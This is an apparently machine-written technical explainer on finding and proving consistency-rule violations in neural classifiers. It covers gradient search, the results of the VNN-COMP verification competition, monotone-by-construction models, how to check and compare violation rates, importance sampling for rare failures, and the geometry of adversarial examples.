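The gradient of a network's output lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. With the weights, a program can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network. Without the weights, a tester has to nudge each input number separately, so an input of 3,000 numbers takes about 3,000 queries.

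To search for violations this way, the tester first turns the rule into a number, called a loss, that grows as the model breaks the rule more badly. Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, did this for models that score whether a relation holds between two things, such as whether a cat is a kind of feline. These models store each thing as a vector, a list of $k$ numbers. One of them, DistMult, gives the statement "thing 1 is a kind of thing 2" the score

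$$\phi(h_1, h_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i \, h_{1,i} \, h_{2,i},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the vectors of the two things and $\theta$ holds the learned parameters for "is a kind of".

The rule is transitivity. If a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal, then a cat is an animal. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(\phi(h_1,h_2),\, \phi(h_2,h_3)) - \phi(h_1,h_3)\big).$$

The loss is positive when the conclusion scores lower than the lower-scoring of the two premises. Minervini and colleagues translate "and" into a minimum, "or" into a maximum and "not" into a change of sign, so many other logical rules can be written in the same form. A monotonicity rule, which requires $x'$ to score at least as high as $x$, has a simpler loss, $\max(0, f(x) - f(x'))$.

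The search works as follows:

1. Start with three random vectors.
2. Bring each vector back to a permitted size, such as length 1. Otherwise the search could increase the loss just by making the vectors longer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the three vectors.
4. Move the vectors a small step along the gradient, and return to step 2.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and both entries of $\theta$ are 1. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Start with $h_1$ and $h_3$ at 30 degrees on either side of $h_2$, hold $h_2$ still, and let the search widen both angles equally. With a step size of 0.3, the first two steps give:

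| Step | Angle from $h_2$ | Each premise | Conclusion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 51° | 0.63 | −0.21 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 71° | 0.32 | −0.80 | 1.12 |

Further steps would bring the loss to its maximum of 1.125, at about 76 degrees. If a positive score counts as "yes", the model's outputs are at first yes for all three statements, which is consistent even though the loss is positive. After one step, they are yes for both premises and no for the conclusion.

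If the conclusion already scores higher than the weaker premise, the loss is 0 and stays at 0 under small changes, so the gradient gives no direction. A tester can avoid this by leaving out the outer maximum during the search.

The three vectors the search ends with usually don't belong to any real things. This suited Minervini and colleagues, who wanted to train the model on its contradictions without teaching it only about particular things. Not being limited to real things also means the search takes little computation, because the amount doesn't depend on how many things the model covers. Trying every ordered triple of 10,000 things would take a trillion checks, and randomly chosen triples often obey the rule already.

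A vector that nobody can enter as an input gives a tester only a possible violation, though. The tester then replaces each of the three vectors with the nearest one that belongs to a real thing and runs the model on the replacements. If the contradiction disappears, the search has not found a violation.

The same approach applies to classifiers that judge whether one sentence entails another, where the tester replaces words. If a word has vector $e$ and the gradient of the loss at that word is $g$, switching to a word with vector $e'$ changes the loss by roughly $(e' - e) \cdot g$. This estimate is rough because a new word is a large change, so the tester tries the most promising replacements on the real model. Transitivity has an advantage over rewording rules because it holds for any three sentences, so the replacements may change the meaning as long as the sentences still make sense.

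### How far gradients help

An annual competition offers a comparison of searches with and without gradients. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how thirteen programs answered questions of the form "does this network obey this rule for every input in this region?" A program could answer by proving that the rule holds or by giving a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

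One set of questions, safeNLP, concerns two small text classifiers. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries to a chatbot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. For each sentence in the class of interest, the researchers wrote variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings, and drew the smallest box that contains all their vectors. The question is whether the classifier puts every point in the box in the right class.

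Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contain a wrongly classified point. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that begins with a gradient search, found one in all 662. SobolBox, which uses only the network's outputs, found one in 203. Both ran on the same type of machine with 20 seconds per question. SobolBox took over a minute on many questions in another set, so more time might have narrowed the gap.

Gradient search can still fail completely. SoundnessBench contains 60 questions, some of which have counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient methods. The best program found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's gradient search found none.

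### How a proof works

Many networks consist of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of earlier values. Each unit has two modes, outputting 0 when $z$ is negative and $z$ when $z$ is positive. If we know the mode of every unit, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check.

Take a tiny credit model with one input, income $x$ in units of \$50,000, and the score

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1).$$

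The rule is that a higher income must not lower the score, for incomes from 0 to 2. As with other rules about pairs of inputs, a proof can use two copies of the model side by side. Let $x \le x'$ be two incomes in this range, and let $D = f(x') - f(x)$. If $D$ can never be negative, the rule holds.

The crudest method tracks the range of each unit. The first unit lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. So $f$ lies between −1 and 4, and $D$ lies between −5 and 5, which doesn't show whether $D$ can be negative. Even the exact range of $f$, from 0 to 3, would only show that $D$ is at least −3. Treating the two copies separately ignores the constraint $x \le x'$, so it can never prove a monotonicity rule unless the score is constant.

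A better method uses straight lines. For incomes from 0 to 2, the second unit never rises above the line $x/2$ and never falls below the line $(x-1)/2$. This gives

$$f(x') \ge 2x' - \tfrac{x'}{2} = 1.5x', \qquad f(x) \le 2x - \tfrac{x-1}{2} = 1.5x + 0.5,$$

so $D \ge 1.5(x' - x) - 0.5 \ge -0.5$. The bound has improved from −5 to −0.5 because the lines keep track of how both scores depend on the incomes.

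The remaining doubt comes from the second unit, whose mode changes at an income of 1. Splitting the problem there leaves three cases:

- If both incomes are at most 1, then $D = 2(x'-x) \ge 0$.
- If both are at least 1, then $D = x'-x \ge 0$.
- If $x \le 1 \le x'$, then $D = x' + 1 - 2x \ge 0$, since $x' + 1$ is at least 2 and $2x$ is at most 2.

The model therefore obeys the rule for all incomes from 0 to 2, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. If training had instead produced a model with $3\max(0,x-1)$ in place of $\max(0, x-1)$, $D$ in the second case would be $x - x'$, which is negative for any two different incomes. The proof attempt would then end with a counterexample, such as incomes of 1 and 2, which get scores of 2 and 1.

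The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It adjusts the slopes of the lines by following a gradient, as would be needed to find the slope of 1/2 above, and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Other programs give a solver an exact description of the network, with an either-or choice for each unit, much as a solver can check a copied decision tree. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of modes. Good bounds let the program rule out huge numbers of them at once, but it may still run out of time before ruling out enough.

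### Why no method is fast on every network

Fluri and colleagues note that proving a network robust to adversarial examples is NP-hard. One set of questions in the competition, SAT ReLU, helps explain why, because it consists of 3-SAT logic problems rewritten as questions about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of statements such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

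Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The unit $\max(0,\ b - a - c)$ equals 1 if $b$ is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to break the statement above, and 0 for every other choice. With one such unit per statement, the output

$$y_1 = 1 - (\text{sum of the units})$$

reaches 1 only if every statement holds. Inputs such as 0.5 would mean neither true nor false, so a second output $y_2$ adds up the quantity $\max(0,x) - \max(0, 2x-1)$ over all the variables. This is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

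The network has an input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A program that quickly answered every question of this kind about networks would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody knows a method that does so, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a tester can't count on a proof within a fixed time, but a particular network may still be easy to check. Four programs in the competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 variables each.

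### The networks that current programs can check

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026. Two researchers built one of the 2026 entries, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It finished second with 3,108 questions solved, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets.

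| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
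| VGG-16, large photos | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the number of parameters. The program proved all 18 statements about VGG-16, by far the largest network here, but each concerns limited changes to the pixels of a single photo. The vision transformers are over a thousand times smaller, yet the program left 77 of 200 questions about them unresolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines, and the proofs were difficult even though the designers of this set had already cut the models down to two or three layers. BERT is also a transformer, with about 110 million parameters in its usual size, so a proof about the whole human-rights classifier would go far beyond what this competition tested. The safeNLP questions cover only a small classifier placed after the language model.

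The table does not give rates for ordinary inputs either, because the designers chose the questions to be informative. For example, they removed photos that a basic method could settle.

Questions that compare two inputs are newer to the competition. Until 2026, its question format could not apply the same network twice, so testers first had to merge two copies into one network. One set of questions covers networks that help run computer systems, for example by estimating how many rows a database query will return. Some of its 194 questions are about monotonicity, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194. In a new set called "monotonic ACAS Xu", four programs found counterexamples to all 50 questions. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this set, so it is unclear how much these violations would matter in an aircraft.

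### Bounding the searched violation rate from both sides

A longer search can only raise the violation rate it finds, and it can't show where the rate would stop rising. Proofs supply an upper limit. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, on 10,000 test images each. The rule is that a classifier must not change an image's label when each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changes by at most a stated amount. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

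| Images and permitted change | Network | Labelled correctly | Proved | Undecided | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| 10 classes, 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| 10 classes, 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| 10 classes, 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| 200 classes, 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
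| 200 classes, 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

The last column is the correctly labelled images minus the proved and undecided ones. This assumes that the program never ran out of time on a mislabelled image, which is likely because such an image breaks the rule even when unchanged.

In the first row, a violation exists near at least 10.9% and at most 17.5% of the images, counting only images that the network labels correctly. No search could find violations near more than 17.5%. For the wide network in the second row, the range is 10.8% to 25.1%. That network is slightly more accurate, but the program could prove less about it, and the results don't show which network has fewer violations.

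### What a proof covers

A proof covers one rule over one stated region of inputs. If a tester proves that a criminal-records classifier obeys the felony rule for people aged 18 to 80 with at most 20 felonies, the proof does not cover people with 21 felonies or the rule for misdemeanors. A proof about one photo covers only small changes to that photo, so each photo needs its own proof.

The region also has to match the rule. In safeNLP, the rule concerns rewordings, but the region is a box of vectors. A new rewording may land outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be false alarms. The proof also covers only the small classifier. If the language model that produces its input vectors gives two equivalent sentences very different vectors, the proof does not rule out a contradiction.

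Rounding creates another gap between a proof and the running program. Many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the software and the order of the calculations. A decision very close to a boundary can therefore change despite a proof that it can't. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If an output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, they accepted the counterexample but did not use it to contradict another program's proof. A tester can reduce the risk by proving something slightly stronger, for example that the right label's score is higher than every other label's by more than any likely rounding error.

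The verifying program may also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Some of these were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate, for instance, had 955 incorrect answers, which its author blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Anyone can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to notice when the program only reports that the rule holds. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is proofs that a separate program can check. Until such proofs are common, a tester can at least run a second verifier and a gradient search on the same question.

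A program called ACT reported that all 200 statements about the vision transformers hold, while the winner could prove only 123. A program that always answered "holds" would have scored as well as ACT. ACT may be right, but a false proof could have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed almost every image with a known violation. Ladner and colleagues report that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound programs.

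### Models that are monotone by construction

A developer can avoid searching for a proof of a monotonicity rule by choosing a model that cannot break the rule. A network made of $\max(0,z)$ units satisfies the rule if none of its weights are negative. If income rises, every unit that uses income stays the same or rises, and so do the units in each later layer and the output. This proof covers every possible income, however many parameters the network has. If only some features need to be monotone, the first-layer weights on the other features may be negative.

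Requiring nonnegative weights excludes many models that obey the rule. The credit model $f$ above is monotone but subtracts its second unit. A network of this kind without negative weights can rise at a steady or increasing rate but cannot level off, as a credit score should when income is already high. One remedy is to combine minimums and maximums of straight lines. The credit model equals $\min(2x,\ x+1)$ for the incomes considered, and since both lines rise, so does their minimum. Networks with this structure can be much larger and still be verified just by checking that no slope is negative.

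Decision trees can be made monotone in a similar way. Wherever a tree splits on a feature, every outcome on the higher side must be at least as large as every outcome on the lower side. The small loan model from Sharma and Wehrheim breaks this rule for contracts. Adding up many trees that follow the rule gives another monotone model. But the guarantee depends on the software that enforces it, and two of the constrained LightGBM models had violations, so such models are still worth testing.

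A developer can also wrap an existing model so that its predicted risk never falls as the number of felonies rises. The wrapper runs the model on the same person with every number of felonies from 0 up to the actual one, and reports the highest risk. An extra felony adds one more prediction, so it can't lower the maximum. For a person with 20 felonies, this takes 21 queries and no access to the weights. But if the model mistakenly predicts a high risk at two felonies, everyone who is otherwise identical and has more felonies will be assigned at least that risk.

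Building a rule into a model makes sense only if the rule is hard, meaning it has no exceptions. A model with a soft rule built in, such as the rule that income rises with age, cannot learn the exceptions, however much data it sees. Developers sometimes build in a false rule by accident. DistMult's formula gives a statement the same score when the two things it relates swap places, so whatever its parameters, it rates "an animal is a kind of cat" exactly as highly as "a cat is a kind of animal". Minervini and colleagues also used ComplEx, an extension of DistMult to complex numbers, whose scores can differ when the order changes.

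## Checking the finds and comparing the two rates

A search or a random test produces a list of apparent violations. Some are errors by the classifier. Others come from chance, from a variant that changed the correct answer, or from a program that compared two outputs incorrectly. A tester should separate the classifier's errors from the rest before reporting a rate.

### Running each find again

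Chance inflates the violation rate more in a search than in a random test, because a search tries many variants of a case and keeps the one that changes the decision. Suppose that wording has no effect on a model's answers, but that each answer has a 1% chance of differing from the usual one. A search that tries 300 variants per case would then find an apparent violation in about 95% of cases.

The tester can expose such finds by running the inputs again several times. The run that produced the find should not count, because the search picked it for its result. In this example, a find due to chance has about a one in a thousand probability of recurring in two or more of five new runs.

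Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations from their main experiment nine times each. Counting the first run, 28% broke the rule in all ten runs, 62% in at least six, and the other 38% in five or fewer. Unstable answers are also a fault, but in that 38% the change to the input may have had little to do with the violation.

A find that recurs every time can still be a false alarm. Among the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, 21% of the real errors recurred in all ten runs, and so did 46% of the false alarms that came from a faulty variant. If a program replaces a word with one that means something else, a good model will correctly change its answer every time.

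Fluri and colleagues ran their forecasting control on GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature 0. Repeating a question gave strong violations in 6% of tests, and rewording it gave them in around 30%. Each forecast was the median of three answers, which removes some of the random variation. The control used 104 questions, so 6% is about six questions, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%.

Fluri and colleagues report this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 gave strong violations for 12.5% of the reworded questions. If its repeated answers also varied strongly for 6% of questions, chance could explain about half of its violations, compared with a fifth for GPT-3.5-turbo. A control on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and it matters more when violations are rarer.

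### Confirming that the rule applied

Cho and colleagues judged 62% of the violations they checked by hand to be real errors, but that figure is an average, and the share of false alarms varies widely between rules. *LLMORPH*, a paper on the tool they used, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. In the earlier studies of language software that Cho and colleagues collected, the rates range from 0% to 57%.

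Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, report a much lower rate for rules that come from formal logic. In each puzzle they test, a model reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Each puzzle is written both in English and as logical formulas. A program rewrites a formula using a law of logic, and the new formula is translated back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" can become "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The correct answer stays the same because the two formulas are equivalent.

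Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their answers in 21% to 29% of 3,091 such pairs. To see how many of these changes were real errors, Zhou and colleagues drew 360 of the 4,613 changed answers at random. GPT-5.4 screened the sample and flagged 54 as doubtful, which people then checked. They found four bad translations and one misread output, so five of the 360 (1.4%) were false alarms.

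This figure is probably too low, since nobody checked the other 306 violations by hand. If 5% of them were also false alarms, the rate would be 5.6%. The screening compared each new English text with its formula, so it could miss a puzzle whose original English never matched its own formula. Zhou and colleagues also count an answer that changed by chance as a real defect. Even so, the gap between 1.4% and 38% is too large for these problems to explain easily. Rewriting a formula is safer than rewriting a sentence, and three fixed labels are easier to compare than two free-text answers.

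A hand-checked sample can correct a violation rate, but only if the sample is representative of all the violations. Suppose one rule produced 900 violations, of which 90% are real, and another produced 100, of which 20% are real. If a tester checks equal numbers from each rule, about 55% of the sample will be real, while the correct share is 830 out of 1,000, or 83%. The tester should therefore weight each rule's result by its number of violations.

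Violations found by search need their own sample to check. A search for large changes in the output will favour variants that accidentally changed the meaning, because a good model's output changes a lot when the meaning does. The violations found this way can therefore include many more false alarms than the ordinary ones, even if the same program wrote all the variants.

### Impossible inputs and duplicates

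For tables of features, the tester should discard finds that describe impossible people, such as someone recorded as a violent recidivist but not as a recidivist. If the person is possible but rare, a violation of a hard rule is still an error and should count toward the searched rate.

Duplicates are common because searches keep returning to inputs that worked. For example, the chess search by Fluri and colleagues looked for boards that Leela scored differently after a 180-degree rotation, and one of the random changes it made to boards was that same rotation. This swaps the two boards in the pair without changing the difference between their scores, so the search can count one contradiction twice unless someone merges the copies.

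For records and texts, the tester can undo the changes in a find one at a time, keeping each reversal that preserves the violation. A variant that adds a felony, removes a misdemeanor and raises the age might reduce to the extra felony alone. Finds that reduce to the same change in the same starting case should count as one. If the list is still too long to check, Cho and colleagues suggest ranking the finds by rule and by the similarity of the outputs, so that people first inspect those least likely to be false alarms.

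### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no violations because the classifier has none or because the search is too weak. To tell which, the tester can plant a violation in a copy of the classifier and run the same search on the copy.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for defences, which are methods meant to stop small changes to an image from altering its label. The published evidence for a defence is usually that a search, or "attack", found few harmful changes. Their test works as follows for each image:

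1. Draw random altered copies of the image. Some are well inside the limit on permitted changes, and others are exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the image and the copies inside the limit, and 1 for the copies at the limit.
4. Check that the new network gets all of these right, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every copy at the limit is now a permitted change that flips the decision.
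5. Run the original search on the new network and record whether it finds such a change.

They also try about as many random changes on the new network as the search makes queries. If random changes succeed as often as the search does, the planted violation was too easy to find and the test means little.

Of thirteen published defences, eleven had evaluations that failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven with stronger attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the remaining two and showed that stronger attacks break those defences as well. An evaluation that fails the test could not have distinguished a weak defence from a strong one, so failure does not by itself show that the defence is weak.

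Passing does not prove that the search is good either, since the planted violation may be easier to find than a natural one. Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, and a search that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified problem. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a second test for such defences, in which the search must find an image that the detector rejects.

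The same idea works for consistency rules. To test whether a search can find violations of the felony rule, a developer could wrap the risk model in code that lowers the prediction for a narrow group, such as people aged 30 to 32 with more than 12 felonies. By varying the size of the group, the developer could measure how rare a violation the search can still find.

Wrapping is less suitable for gradient-based searches, because an abrupt rule added from outside has no slope for the search to follow. The search would then fail on the plant for a reason unrelated to the model. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this by keeping the network's own layers, so whatever hinders the search in the original network is likely to hinder it in the copy too.

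### What a fair comparison requires

Once both lists are clean, the tester can compare the violation rate on ordinary inputs with the rate on inputs found by search. The comparison is fair only if both rates use the same rule, unit, threshold and budget.

Suppose that each random change to a defendant's record has a 0.5% chance of breaking the bail rule, independently of the others, and that a search with 100 queries per defendant finds a violation for 60% of defendants. Dividing 60% by 0.5% gives a misleading ratio of 120, because the 0.5% is per change and the 60% is per defendant. With ten random changes per defendant, about 5% of defendants have a violation, and the ratio is 12. With 100 random changes, about 39% do, and the ratio is only 1.5.

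The ratio of 1.5 measures how much the search gains by choosing its queries well. The ratio of 12 or 120 also includes the effect of making more queries. A tester who wants to recommend a search method should report the ratio at equal numbers of queries.

The threshold matters too, since evolutionary search on chess boards beat random sampling only for larger differences in score.

### Turning targeted samples into an ordinary rate

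A searched rate does not estimate how often the classifier fails in use, but a targeted sample can do so if the tester knows how strongly it favoured each input. Write $p(x)$ for the chance of drawing input $x$ from the ordinary data, $q(x)$ for its chance in the targeted sample, and $v(x)$ for a number that is 1 if $x$ gives a violation and 0 otherwise. The ordinary violation rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,v(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,v(x),$$

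so the tester can draw $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the targeted sample and estimate the rate by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,v(x_i).$$

The more a violation is over-represented in the sample, the less weight it gets. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it for text generated by language models.

Suppose that 0.5% of real defendants have more than 15 earlier offences, and that a tester draws half of a sample of 10,000 from this group. The group is then 100 times as common in the sample as in real life. If the tester finds 40 violations, all in this group, each counts as $1/100$. The estimated violation rate is $0.4/10{,}000$, or 0.004%, with an interval of about 0.003% to 0.005%. An ordinary sample of 10,000 would probably contain no violations, and it would take about a million ordinary draws to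 expect 40.

The interval assumes that every violation lies inside the favoured group, but the sample barely tests this because only 5,000 draws came from the other 99.5% of defendants. By the $3/n$ bound, finding no violations in those draws still allows a rate of up to 0.06%, fifteen times the estimate. A single violation outside the group would have a weight of about two and raise the estimate from 0.004% to 0.024%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the targeted sample rarely reaches some of the failures that occur in ordinary use, the weights on those failures become very large and the estimate becomes unstable.

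Evolutionary search cannot supply the weights because nobody can calculate $q(x)$ for it. Its chance of reaching a given board depends on every earlier selection, exchange and random change. Its finds can still suggest where to sample. For example, if most violations from a search involve defendants with long records, the tester can define that group and draw a new sample with known probabilities, leaving the original finds out of the estimate.

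Some methods guide a search while keeping track of the weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but pause regularly to shift effort towards the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. When methods of this kind split a promising candidate into two copies, each copy gets half of its weight, so the total weight doesn't change. Evolutionary search also copies promising candidates, but it doesn't track their weights.

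Most of this recent work estimates how often a model produces a rare answer to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 targeted samples gave nearly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most of the harmful requests in a benchmark. This check cannot cover the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no example of a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers.

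The ordinary violation rate concerns rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure does not reveal its probability, and credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs in 2025. For text, a tester could draw inputs from a language model, since it assigns a probability to every text it writes. The estimate would then describe that model's texts, which may differ from those people send.

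### Why the two rates can differ so much

Geometry explains how a classifier can almost never fail on random inputs and still have failures close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier must predict which sphere the point is on. Moving a point around its own sphere never changes the correct answer, so this invariance rule has no exceptions.

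A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that used the network's gradients, and brought the point back to its own sphere after every step, still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem links the two quantities. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere gets the wrong label, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

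$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability $\mu$. For 500 dimensions this gives:

| Share mislabelled | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.23 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

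This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. If we call any direction "north", a random point's height above the equator is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, while the pole is at height 1. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around the pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere must reach down to a height of 0.10, which is close to nearly every point. The 60 networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so the only way to push errors much farther away on this task is to make far fewer of them.

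A simpler network shows how random testing can miss errors. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it adds up 500 squared coordinates, each multiplied by a learned coefficient, and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, well over half of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the coefficients average out. But if one coefficient is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along that direction gets a total of 1.2 and the wrong label. A gradient search moves toward such directions, while random points almost never land near them.

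These results are for spheres, but Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap on real images in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used gradients to search for a small change to each image that changed the network's label for it. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. For the first three data sets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives the medians over pairs, measured on test images. The random rows count only images for which the gradient search had succeeded.

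| | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | GTSRB (traffic signs) | ImageNet (large photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% |
| A chosen change altered the label | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| A random change did, up to 2× as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not tested |
| Up to 5× as large | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Up to 10× as large | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

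To explain this, Sutton and colleagues consider an image close to a flat boundary between two labels. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary. In $n$ dimensions, a random change typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in that direction. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 numbers, so this fraction is about 1/55. They prove that the chance of a random change crossing the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

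The flat-boundary assumption explains why random changes do worse than chosen ones, but it exaggerates the difference. For a CIFAR-10 photo, it implies that 2,000 random changes ten times the size of the chosen one would cross the boundary about 0.003% of the time, but the measured figure is 40.6%. The real boundaries may curve towards the images, or the gradient search may have missed smaller changes that cross them.

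Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If typical inputs lie extremely close to the boundary, the probability that a random change crosses it does not shrink as dimensions are added. The gap therefore depends on inputs lying some distance from the boundary and on there being many directions to search. For the bail decision, where the tester changes only four entries, the geometric argument is weak, and random changes may find most of what a search would.

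### Searches confined to the training distribution

The gap between the two rates does not arise only because searched inputs are unnatural. In the sphere task, the search never left the two spheres, and the data cover each sphere evenly, so the errors it found were exactly as likely to turn up as any other points. Many individual finds in other tasks are unnatural, though. A camera would never produce a photo with carefully computed noise, and a classifier's failure on one may not matter to anyone.

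Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested the objection further. They first trained classifiers on points from two separate, evenly filled regions. They then used an evolutionary method, CMA-Search, to look for errors near points the classifiers had labelled correctly, and counted only errors inside the region the training data came from. Classifiers with over 99% accuracy on random test points had such errors near almost every point.

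Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in their sphere task below 100 dimensions, but cautioned that errors might still exist. CMA-Search found errors on a similar task in 20 dimensions. Most of them disappeared with enough training data, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount needed almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough.

Madan and colleagues then used computer graphics to produce images of everyday objects, with the camera and lighting drawn evenly from fixed ranges. They had set the ranges themselves, so they knew whether any new image belonged to the training distribution. Starting from correctly labelled images, CMA-Search found errors in over 71% of cases by changing the camera, whose position shifted by 1.83% on average, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting. Anyone could take such pictures without trying to cause an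 error.

The 71% is less striking because the classifiers were not very accurate. They mislabelled 18% to 42% of new random images of the objects they had trained on. A search that tries many nearby views would often succeed against such a classifier even without guidance. Comparing the search with the same number of random views near each starting image would show how much the guidance adds.

These experiments weaken the claim that searched inputs are unnatural, but not the claim that they are rare. On the sphere task, the network made no errors on 20 million random points, which limits its ordinary error rate to about 1.5 in ten million. The nearby errors matter when people can adjust their inputs, as when a loan applicant changes the requested amount until the bank approves the loan.

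## What test accuracy does and does not show

Developers nearly always report a classifier's test accuracy but rarely its violation rate. Accuracy limits how often a classifier can contradict itself on ordinary inputs, but gives almost no information about how often it does so on deliberately chosen ones.

### How errors limit violations

Take a rule about pairs of inputs, such as the bail rule, and draw pairs at random. Write $e_1$ for the share of pairs in which the classifier gets the original input wrong, $e_2$ for the share in which it gets the changed input wrong, and $v$ for the share that break the rule. Every violating pair contains at least one error, so it counts towards $e_1$, $e_2$ or both. Therefore

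$$v \le e_1 + e_2.$$

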